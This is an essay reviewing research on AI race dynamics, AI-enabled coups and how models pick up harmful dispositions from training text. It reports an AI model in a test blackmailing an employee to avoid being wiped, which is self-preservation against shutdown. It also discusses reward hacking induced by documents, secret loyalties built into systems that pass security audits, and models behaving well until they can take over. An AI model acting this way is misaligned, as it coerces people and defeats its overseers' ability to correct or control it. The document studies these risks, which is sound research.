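1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
2. States understand this, and care most about their own survival.
3. A state would therefore see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the rival could finish.
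4. Only a very rapid jump in AI capabilities could give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A rapid jump leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat any army would endanger its own builders if they lost control of it.
5. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their fellow citizens as easily as foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end American democracy.
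6. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it thought others were doing so.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project might avoid provoking an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and America would have no need to. America might keep the project secret, but other countries would notice the enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem either, because it would give China more reason to attack, while weak security would let Chinese spies steal the results and erase America's lead.

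Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They say that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is nearly built, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a government could see that its rival's AI systems had begun improving themselves very fast. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. If Fearon is right, the first premise is false, which removes much of the danger of war and also the main military reason to race.

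The step to the sixth claim is the weakest. The dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny all make racing less attractive, but mutual restraint is stable only if racing looks worse than restraint to a state whose rival has already stopped. Such a state could take its time over safety, so it would face less danger than in a close race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't show that the remaining danger would be enough to deter it from racing.

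In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on the risk of catastrophe. One country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released. Babic and Wong therefore compare AI to a stag hunt, in which countries gain more by trading and by preventing dangerous misunderstandings than by working alone. This is a good argument about commercial AI, but it doesn't apply to military dominance, because two countries cannot both dominate each other.

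### A government that expects to win safely

Trust will not restrain a government that thinks it can win a race without disaster. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, a safe victory at 12 and a disaster at 0, and let *r* be the probability of disaster if it races while its rival holds back. Racing is then worth 12 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 10 whenever *r* is below about 17%. A government that puts *r* at 5% expects 11.4 from racing, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. A government that puts *r* at 30% expects only 8.4, and would hold back if it trusted its rival enough. Deterring a government takes a higher risk of disaster if it values victory more. For example, if a safe victory is worth 20, *r* has to exceed 50%.

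Some people do expect a safe victory. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a large American lead would make superintelligence safer, because America could use part of the lead to work on alignment and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first. It also assumes that Washington would use the lead for safety, though the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. A post titled *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that an advocate of racing must also believe that racing is still the best bet after rivals react. These objections are strong, but they affect a government's choice only if the government accepts them.

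Fear of losing has a different effect from confidence in winning. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this fear to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. A government that feels this way will race if its rival is racing, even at great risk. It may still hold back if it trusts the rival enough to be very confident that the rival has stopped, because the rival then can't defeat it.

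Trust can even do harm. Babic and Wong describe a scene from the film *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff, and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather swerve than die, but would most like the other to swerve. A driver who becomes sure that the other will swerve has more reason to keep going. Askell and colleagues note that more trust makes cooperation less attractive in games of this type. Rival governments would be in the same position if each thought that racing alone would benefit it but that both racing would be the worst possible outcome.

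One confident developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If developers disagree about the danger, the least worried one is likely to go ahead first.

### Changing beliefs and payoffs

People who think trust is decisive can reply that a government's estimate of *r* is a belief, which evidence can change. Askell and colleagues say that one obstacle to cooperation is the mistaken belief that developers can ignore safety risks, and they propose correcting it. In the example above, evidence that raised *r* from 5% to 30% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If holding back alone is worth 0 and a joint race is worth 1, the government would then hold back once it was more than 38% confident that its rival would too. Each side would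 also need to know that the other had seen and believed the evidence.

However, evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. If a system broke out of a secure laboratory, a government might conclude both that *r* was 30% and that a safe victory was worth 20 instead of 12. Racing alone would then be worth 14, and the government would have more reason to race than before the accident.

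Verification can restrain even a government that doubts the danger. Suppose the government that expects 11.4 from racing alone has agreed with its rival to hold back. If inspectors catch it cheating early enough, the rival starts racing too and both end up with 1. Cheating is therefore worth less than keeping the agreement if the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 13%. If the government valued a safe victory at 30 instead of 12, that chance would have to exceed 67%. A government so sure of winning that it preferred a joint race to mutual restraint would have no reason to sign an agreement.

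Katzke and Futerman say arms treaties often fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Treaties work best when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian technology, and when the technology has not spread through the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. But companies already build very large data centres for commercial AI, so inspectors might struggle to tell when an ordinary project had become a forbidden one. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make large data centres an unreliable sign of such a project. The experts in Perry World House's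 *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI.

For this reason Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research, which a state can do without trusting anyone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Similarly, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Shared research would make a race less deadly, but it could also make one more likely, because a government that believed the alignment problem was nearly solved would lower its estimate of *r*. Sharing would still be worthwhile if it reduced the danger of each race by more than it increased the chance of one.

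### Evidence that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would show whether leaders would still want to build superintelligence if they assumed their rival had verifiably stopped. If they would, more trust would not restrain them. Speeches are a poor guide because governments have reasons to sound peaceful abroad and determined at home. Records of private deliberations would be better evidence, as would decisions in which a government gave up something it valued.

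Researchers could also study what happens after one side sends a signal. If Chinese spending on the most advanced AI rose after American declarations of a race and slowed after credible reassurance, expectations would be driving much of the competition. If spending followed technical breakthroughs and commercial demand whatever Washington did, expectations would matter much less. The clearest test would be a government that could continue alone but had reliable evidence that its rivals had halted. If Katzke and Futerman are right, that government would stop too.

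## The view that the main danger is people who seek power

Some researchers worry mainly about who would command advanced AI and whether anyone could stop them. They think this danger could be as serious as misalignment, and that successful alignment would make it worse. If rival governments came to trust one another, took their time and solved the alignment problem, their AI systems would do what their operators wanted, and the danger would depend on what that was.

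### Why obedient AI could be dangerous

Friederich (2023) argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that an aligned AI system far more capable than any person would make its operators far more powerful than anyone else. A group that controlled the only such system might have more power than a nuclear arsenal would give it, because it could strike chosen targets instead of destroying whole cities.

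Friederich describes how a dictator could use AI surveillance against opponents at home and AI weapons against rivals abroad. Research into ageing might keep the dictator alive for much longer, which would avoid the succession struggles that often weaken dictatorships. The dictator might also hand over so much work to the AI that it ended up in control instead.

Friederich considers each of these scenarios extremely speculative and bases the argument instead on how long the danger would last. Misalignment is mainly a danger of the transition to advanced AI, and nearly disappears once developers know how to align their systems and do so. But the danger of abuse lasts as long as aligned systems exist. Operators who begin by using AI to fight poverty may change as they get used to power, or other people may replace them. Friederich concludes that catastrophic abuse is probable eventually, and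 perhaps inevitable.

Whether abuse is inevitable depends on the hazard rate, the chance of abuse per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the rate stays at 1% a year, the chance of abuse within a century is 63%, and abuse is almost certain eventually. But if the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that abuse ever happens is only about 18%. To show that abuse is inevitable, Friederich would have to show that institutions could not keep bringing the rate down.

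Friederich doubts the usual remedies. Several states with aligned AI might restrain one another, but nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when someone has used a nuclear weapon, whereas an AI attack could consist of many small acts that the attacker denies. A law could reserve the most powerful systems for elected leaders and limit how those leaders used them, but a system that always obeyed its operator would not enforce the law against that person. Friederich compares such a system to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the rules.

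Friederich proposes AI that no individual can command. It would support human welfare and rights, somewhat as a constitutional court or an independent university does, and would resist anyone who tried to take it over. But a system able to refuse a dictator might also refuse engineers who wanted to correct it. If its values were slightly wrong, the safeguard against human abuse would make loss of control more likely. A more modest design is AI that obeys its operators within the law, but this gives little protection against people who can change the law.

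### Who gains power

Friederich's argument works even if the operators are no worse than other people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, give reasons to think they might be worse. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends, with little concern for morality.
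- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Most people have at least one of these traits to a small degree. People who are high in one tend to be high in the others, so some psychologists measure a single "dark factor" underlying them all.

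People with these traits tend to want power more than others do. They may also be better at getting it, since they have fewer scruples about lying and making threats, and narcissists often make a good first impression. In a study by Babiak and colleagues, managers with psychopathic traits communicated well and thought strategically, although they managed people badly. The same traits also hold some people back. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely than most people to end up in prison or homeless, and narcissists can fall out of favour as others get to know them.

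Circumstances affect which of these tendencies prevails. Althaus and Baumann think that revolutions and political instability help ruthless people gain power, while democracies probably select more trustworthy leaders. If advanced AI causes upheaval, it could therefore bring worse people to power just as power becomes more dangerous. Such people would also make accidents and misalignment more likely. Psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking, and a reckless leader might ignore warning signs in an AI project.

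Estimates of how common these traits are vary a lot with the method. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and put psychopathy at 4.5% of the population. The figure was 1.2% when measured with a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, and 12.9% in certain professional groups that included managers. Trull and colleagues found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2% of American adults, but a stricter definition reduced the figure from the same survey to 1.0%. Moshagen and colleagues gave a questionnaire to more than 37,000 people, and about 17% agreed that they wanted to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them.

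Even the lower rates would matter if enough leaders held power in succession. If 4.5% of leaders would abuse unchecked power, and each leader's character is independent of the last one's, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 15 successive leaders would abuse it. At a rate of 12.9%, the chance reaches about 50% with only five leaders. These figures are only illustrations, because many psychopaths would not become tyrants and some people who are not psychopaths would.

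There is little direct evidence about people in high office. Maier and colleagues found that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on the dark factor than German students did, on a five-point scale. But politicians differ from students in many other ways, and both groups rated themselves on questionnaires, where clever people can lie. A malevolent person with good self-control may also never be seen by a psychiatrist or tried in court.

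Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen humanity's long-term prospects fairly weak. They point out that although Hitler, Mao and Stalin all seem to have had several dark traits, historians probably look harder for such traits in leaders who did great harm. Extreme ideologies or political instability might also explain much of the harm these leaders did.

There is better evidence that individual leaders matter when nobody can restrain them. Jones and Olken (2005) studied countries whose leaders had died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of the deaths was unrelated to the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, mainly in autocracies. The study measured growth rather than cruelty, and it did not identify which traits made the difference. But it suggests that leaders' character would matter more if AI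 removed the checks on them.

Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests of malevolence that people cannot fake, and organisations to use them when filling very powerful posts. They acknowledge that governments could misuse such tests to label their opponents as psychopaths. A test would also do nothing about a leader already in office who could refuse to take it.

### How AI could make a coup easier

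Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments depend on people who can refuse orders. This argument applies especially to coups, because a plotter needs many accomplices quickly. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-enabled coups* how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the head of state alone. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, and the systems would pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

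Needing human accomplices makes a coup harder to carry out. Suppose a coup fails if any one of 50 officers refuses, and each is 90% likely to go along. The coup then has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, compared with 35% if it needs only ten officers. If AI replaces all the officers, nobody is left to refuse. Real officers don't decide independently, since many wait to see who is winning, so the need for accomplices protects less than this calculation suggests. Still, the example shows how AI could make the risk depend less on the ordinary decency of many people and more on the ambitions of a few.

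A small group might not need a coup to take power. In an interview that Qureshi published, Hadshar describes an elite that uses vast AI workforces to get around courts, legislatures and elections without abolishing them. These institutions developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and they may be too slow to restrain AI.

One reply posted under *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would also help misaligned AI take power. The plotter would have to trust AI systems with weapons and official powers while removing the people who could have supervised them. If the systems had hidden aims, they could keep the power they had seized for themselves. On this argument, preventing coups would reduce both dangers.

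Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could compromise all of it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seekers already in authority might remove any of these safeguards that got in their way. The safeguards would therefore work best if people set them up early and gave control to someone other than the leaders they restrain.

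### Domination as a cause of catastrophe

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks power-seeking causes most of the large dangers humanity faces, including those from AI. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is about societies built on dominance, which Kemp calls Goliaths. According to ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*, the book draws on more than 400 collapses over 5,000 years.

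According to a review on Resilience, Kemp thinks Goliaths arose under three conditions. Farmers grew grain, which a strong group could store or steal. Some groups gained weapons that others could not easily get. People who had once walked away from bullies now lived in places they could not leave. Rulers with dark traits did well under these conditions, and war became common.

Advanced AI could recreate all of these conditions. A few companies own the data centres, a superintelligence could be a weapon that only one group has, and nobody could move beyond the reach of a world government that ran on it. This comparison is the most useful part of Kemp's argument about AI because it identifies conditions that people could change, for example by spreading the ownership of data centres or keeping some countries independent of any one AI supplier.

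Kemp's psychological claims are harder to support. In an interview that the Burlington Gazette reposted, Kemp describes the leaders of the United States, Russia and China as a walking version of the "dark triad" (the Dark Tetrad without sadism) and blames global risks on large, psychopathic corporations and groups, which he calls "agents of doom". Nobody can reliably diagnose a living leader from a distance, let alone a Bronze Age king. A corporation staffed by ordinary people can also do terrible harm because of its incentives, as the selection argument predicts. Studying hierarchies that collapsed cannot by itself show that hierarchy caused the collapse, because nearly every large state of the past 5,000 years was hierarchical.

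### Ending a race without creating a tyrant

Many proposals for stopping an AI race conflict with the goal of preventing tyranny. A single authority that controlled all advanced AI could prevent rivals from racing, but someone seeking power would then need to capture only that authority. Spreading control among many developers makes it harder for anyone to dominate the rest, but each developer feels pressure to race, and any one might build an unsafe superintelligence.

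The earlier formula implies that someone who thinks misalignment is nearly always fatal should accept a much greater risk of tyranny than someone who thinks it is often survivable. In the example where rivals race, the total probability of catastrophe was 0.60. If central control cuts the chance that someone builds an unsafe superintelligence from 0.6 to 0.2, it lowers that total as long as q₀, which includes the risk of tyranny, stays below about 0.53. If q, the chance that an unsafe superintelligence would be catastrophic, is only 0.3, the total without central control is 0.24, and central control lowers it only if q₀ stays below about 0.23.

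Friederich reaches a similar conclusion about policy. If misalignment is the greater danger, democracies should slow development to give researchers time. If abuse of power is the greater danger, they should start regulating AI companies at once, so that advanced AI never becomes the private tool of its operators. Once people had that much power, it might be impossible to persuade them to give it up. Friederich also sees appeal in democracies developing AI before dictatorships do, but warns that hurrying would be very dangerous if misalignment were the main risk.

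The conflict is much stronger for some kinds of central control than for others. The head of a single project to build superintelligence could use the system to seize power. An inspectorate that only stopped others from building superintelligence would have no such system, although it might need intrusive surveillance powers. Friederich worries about those powers, and also that a ban within democracies would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

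It may also be possible to centralise development while dividing control over how the system is used. Several governments could share a project and require each other's consent before using its most dangerous capabilities. This would end the race between them and let each one stop the others from abusing the system. The arrangement would fail if one government got sole control of the computers, or if all of them joined together against their own citizens.

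### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Which of these risks matters more depends partly on which outcome would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson compares a takeover by AI with a takeover by a person or small group using AI. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, but calls the piece a rough research note.

The argument starts from Davidson's claim that current AI systems are nicer than most people because they acquire their values differently. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. Developers can watch AI systems much more closely and reward them for being kind and honest.

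But even if AI systems have better values than people on average, the systems that would seize power could have worse values than the people who would. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and the scores follow bell curves. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 30 because we know less about what they will value. If only those who score below 40 would take over, the people who did so would average about 35 and the AI systems about 22.

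Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence that an AI system has bad values, but thinks this example overstates how strong that evidence is. Whether a system seizes power depends largely on whether it respects rules and accepts human control. Developers might fail to teach it these things but still teach it to care about people. A human who seized power would also be more likely than average to have dark traits. People can want revenge or enjoy cruelty, whereas an AI system with strange goals would have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. However, a dictator with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people, and might treat them better than while gaining power.

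Davidson's main doubt is about future training, because developers may train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less emphasis on kindness. A system trained this way might fill the future with efficient activity that has almost no value to anyone.

A more basic objection, raised in replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, is that a clever enough system would behave well until it had a chance to take over, so its kindness would be no evidence about its values. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that many different goals would earn the same scores in training. Another reply is that an AI takeover would be much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and that people living under a tyrant might one day become free.

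One response to the point about extinction, in the same discussion, is that past tyrants needed other people to fight, work and govern for them. Nobody has ever had the power to replace everyone with machines, so history can't show how a person with that power would behave. A dictator might keep people alive to be loved or feared by them, but might also find AI companions just as satisfying.

Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. Davidson may be right if it is easy, because an AI system that took over would then probably have fairly good values. If alignment is hard, the system's goals could be almost anything, and a human dictator would usually be less bad. Davidson's comparison is weakest where AI takeover is most likely, because the alignment failures that lead a system to seize power would also tend to give it worse values.

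In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should voluntarily give most high-stakes decisions to AI once systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The systems would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Handing over these decisions could protect people from a human tyrant, but if the tests missed a flaw, people might be unable to take the decisions back. Some precautions make sense whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse. For example, protecting AI systems from theft keeps them away from would-be dictators and makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere.

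### Testing the danger from power-seekers

Psychologists could learn more by measuring people's traits before they gain power, ideally through reports from former colleagues, and then following their careers. If people who scored high abused their positions more often than others under the same checks, that would support screening candidates. If abuse depended almost entirely on the checks, screening would achieve little, and reformers should concentrate on institutions.

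Developers can test the coup mechanism more directly. One team could hide a loyalty in an AI system and see whether independent auditors found it. Officials could also join exercises where a leader orders AI systems to detain legislators or cancel an election. If the systems refused reliably, they would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide. In the hardest test, the leader would order engineers to retrain the systems, and the exercise would check whether they still refused.

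## The view that AI systems learn human dispositions

Some researchers think AI systems can pick up harmful tendencies from records of how people treat one another, without anybody intending it. A would-be dictator, by contrast, has to order a system to do harm or secretly train it to. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, which includes threats, frauds and conquests as well as acts of kindness. In post-training, developers reward it for being helpful and harmless. If post-training leaves gaps, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

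Much of the debate concerns a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A model handling email for a fictional organisation discovers that Kyle, an employee who is having an affair, is about to wipe the model. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

### Blackmail as a kind of bargain

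Sornette and colleagues explain this behaviour with relational models theory, which the anthropologist Alan Fiske developed to describe how people deal with one another. The theory has four basic kinds of relationship:

- In communal sharing, people treat what they have as belonging to the group and don't keep count, as many families do with food.
- In authority ranking, subordinates obey superiors, who owe them guidance and protection in return.
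- In equality matching, people keep things even, for instance by taking turns, returning favours or taking revenge in kind.
- In market pricing, people deal in proportions, such as prices, wages, or costs weighed against benefits.

One relationship can combine several of these. Sornette and colleagues describe blackmail as a mixture of authority ranking and market pricing. Blackmailers can impose terms, as a superior can, but they accept none of a superior's duties, and they sell their silence. Sornette and colleagues place blackmail on a continuum with ordinary bargaining, take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopoly, ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties. In each case one side takes what its leverage allows, and the cases differ in how lopsided that leverage is. They also include recent trade talks in which the United States presented tariffs to its allies as better than the alternative.

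On this account, a model that blackmails Kyle is applying what it learned about which strategies people use in which circumstances, not malfunctioning. It is usually cooperative because most recorded interactions are between people who will meet again and are not in danger. Post-training strengthens this cooperative tendency but doesn't erase the others, so coercion becomes more likely when the model has leverage, has few alternatives and faces a threat to its existence. Sornette and colleagues compare safety training to human self-control, which often fails under stress.

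This is a better explanation of why a model can think of blackmail than of why it would choose blackmail so often. The written record also contains laws against blackmail and much disgust at it. A model that reproduced human conduct would blackmail about as often as people do, and probably far fewer than 96% of office workers would use a colleague's affair to save their jobs. Fiction is a closer match. When a story introduces a secret affair and a looming dismissal, readers expect someone to use the affair to prevent the dismissal. The model may therefore be copying what people write about more than what they do.

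### Dark traits in people and in models

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in people and in language models. The study began with 318 people recruited online, who filled in personality questionnaires, said whether they would cause harm in various moral dilemmas, and played a game in which they could gain by lying to another player. Of these, 277 had complete results on the behavioural tasks. People more willing to cause harm for a greater good tended to score higher on Machiavellianism, and people who lied more tended to score higher on narcissism.

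Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, training them further on a small set of examples. The examples were statements from standard personality questionnaires, each paired with the answer that scores highest for a dark trait. There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism and about 140 for all three traits together. None of the examples was an instruction to lie or hurt anyone. The researchers also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers, for a total of 56 fine-tuned models. The table compares the original models with those trained on all three dark traits.

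| Measure | Original models | Dark models |
|---|---|---|
| Would cause harm that is wrong both in principle and in its results | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Would cause harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% |
| Self-serving lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.44 |

Some of this change may have occurred because fine-tuning made the models worse at following instructions. A model that answered at random would endorse harm 50% of the time and tell 1.5 lies on average, but random answers can't explain the rise from 49.6% to 71.9%. The light models also scored lower than the originals on a separate test of dark traits, so the content of the examples mattered.

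The resemblance to people is looser than the paper suggests. In the human sample, the other measures predicted psychopathy fairly well, but they predicted narcissism no better than guessing the average score for everyone. All the dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait their training had targeted. Their pretraining data probably also included a lot of psychology, so they may have been reproducing what psychologists write about manipulative people. Either way, a few dozen examples were enough to bring out a broadly antisocial character, which is a risk if a developer includes such examples in the training data by accident or a user adds them on purpose.

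### Stories about misbehaving AI

Models may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. If pretraining text contains many predictions that powerful AI will deceive people and resist being switched off, a model that learns it is an AI may act that way. Turner was cautious about the size of the effect and told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical" (*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*).

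Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four fairly small models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed, including fiction about evil machines. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios covered the same topics as the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents had not drawn on.

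| Pretraining text | Bad choices, same topics | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples clearly helped. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding them made little difference on the same topics and none on the others. The worst model may have been guessing, since random choices would also score 50%.

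The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training could more easily correct behaviour that the model already represented clearly. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choices between two options are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real tools.

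In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues found a similar effect in research at Anthropic, published as *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. Their largest model did this in 4.7% of cases at first, 9.1% after training on documents that described Claude as prone to it, and 3.5% after training on documents that said Claude never did it. Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. But when the researchers further trained models with rewards for hacking, those that had been trained on the first set of documents became much more reward-seeking than the others. Documents that seem harmless after one round of training could therefore still affect how a model responds to the next.

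AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* emphasises how much post-training weakened the effect. The group thinks text about dangerous AI affects a model only if it is extremely prominent and little post-training follows, and that any one scenario adds very little to what has already been written. The group writes such scenarios itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument is a good reason for writers not to censor themselves, but it doesn't show that all such text taken together is harmless.

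The blackmail test gives some evidence about a commercial model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that pretraining was largely responsible for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so it had taught Claude little about how to act when using tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing an AI in a story. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

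Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In a firmer statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil. But the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones, so the success of this remedy doesn't show that the bad stories caused the problem. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

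### Power-seeking without a human example

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that power helps with almost any goal, a superintelligence would seek it regardless of what its training text contains about people or AI. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book, they say the problem is indifference rather than malice, so the system could be dangerous without having learned cruelty from anyone.

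*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that there is some truth in this argument, but that it is unlikely to predict much about an agent whose goals are unknown. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, so it may be much more useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do than what a chatbot would do.

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out that imitating people gave language models fairly human goals, but that developers now also train them by trial and error to solve difficult problems. Game-playing programs trained in a similar way developed strategies that people found alien. If trial-and-error training comes to dominate, the human tendencies from pretraining could fade, including the kind ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits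 of their documents lasted through trial-and-error training, but their training rewarded harmlessness, which made it an easier test than training that rewards only success.

Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, questions the usual assumption that AI systems would seek the same kinds of power as people. An AI system needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, to decide what would be useful. If its world model is unlike ours, it may not seek money, weapons, political influence or any other familiar kind of power. That weakens the usual case for catastrophe. But the system might discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of, and people guarding against the familiar kinds could miss them. Wang therefore wants researchers to study whether AI systems understand the world as people do, as well as whether they share human values.

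Wang's argument applies less obviously to language models, whose world models come largely from human writing. It is more troubling for systems that learn mainly from simulations or their own experiments.

### What filtering would change

The accounts predict different results if developers removed some of the pretraining text.

| Text removed | If models learn from human dealings | If models learn from text about AI | If power is useful for almost any goal |
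|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving AI | Little change, because human coercion remains in the text | Much less misbehaviour | Little lasting change in very capable systems |
| People coercing one another | Less coercion in familiar situations, but unpredictable failures under pressure | Little change | Little lasting change in very capable systems |

Wang's argument suggests that removing a lot of human conduct could make a system's world model stranger and its misbehaviour harder to recognise. The argument doesn't show whether misbehaviour would rise or fall.

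When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI but left records of human coercion, bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. This supports the idea that models learn from text about AI, at least for small models. The remaining 31% could have come from human conduct or from imperfect guessing. None of these experiments removed the records of human coercion. Doing so would be very difficult because they appear throughout history, law and the news.

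Sornette and colleagues oppose such filtering anyway. They want developers to disclose what they leave out, and they think a model trained without examples of wrongdoing will be unprepared for situations where it has to avoid wrongdoing. The results from Tice and colleagues give this argument some support. Adding documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

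Filtering the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning is also difficult. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers prompted a model to produce examples of an AI agent behaving badly, then removed the visibly harmful actions. Models trained on the rest still became misaligned, perhaps because the choice or order of the remaining actions still reflected the tendency to behave badly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a method for predicting which examples would cause misalignment. In one test, fine-tuning increased misalignment by 0.13 with the full dataset, 0.09 without the flagged examples, and 0.21 without a random half of the data. Comparisons with random deletions of the same size gave mixed results, so the method is promising but far from reliable.

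### How society behaves and what developers choose

So far, the choice of training text seems to matter more than how society behaves. Tice and colleagues reduced a model's bad choices from 45% to 9% by training it on invented documents, without any change in society. An AI could in principle be gentler or more ruthless than the society that trains it.

The dispositions an AI learns then depend partly on the dispositions of its developers. Training on good examples reduced average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and a company in a close race might not accept even that loss. A government that wanted an AI to intimidate its enemies could choose ruthless examples. If careful training still works on much more capable systems, then q, the probability that an unsafe superintelligence is catastrophic, depends partly on who builds it, contrary to what Yudkowsky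 and Soares believe.

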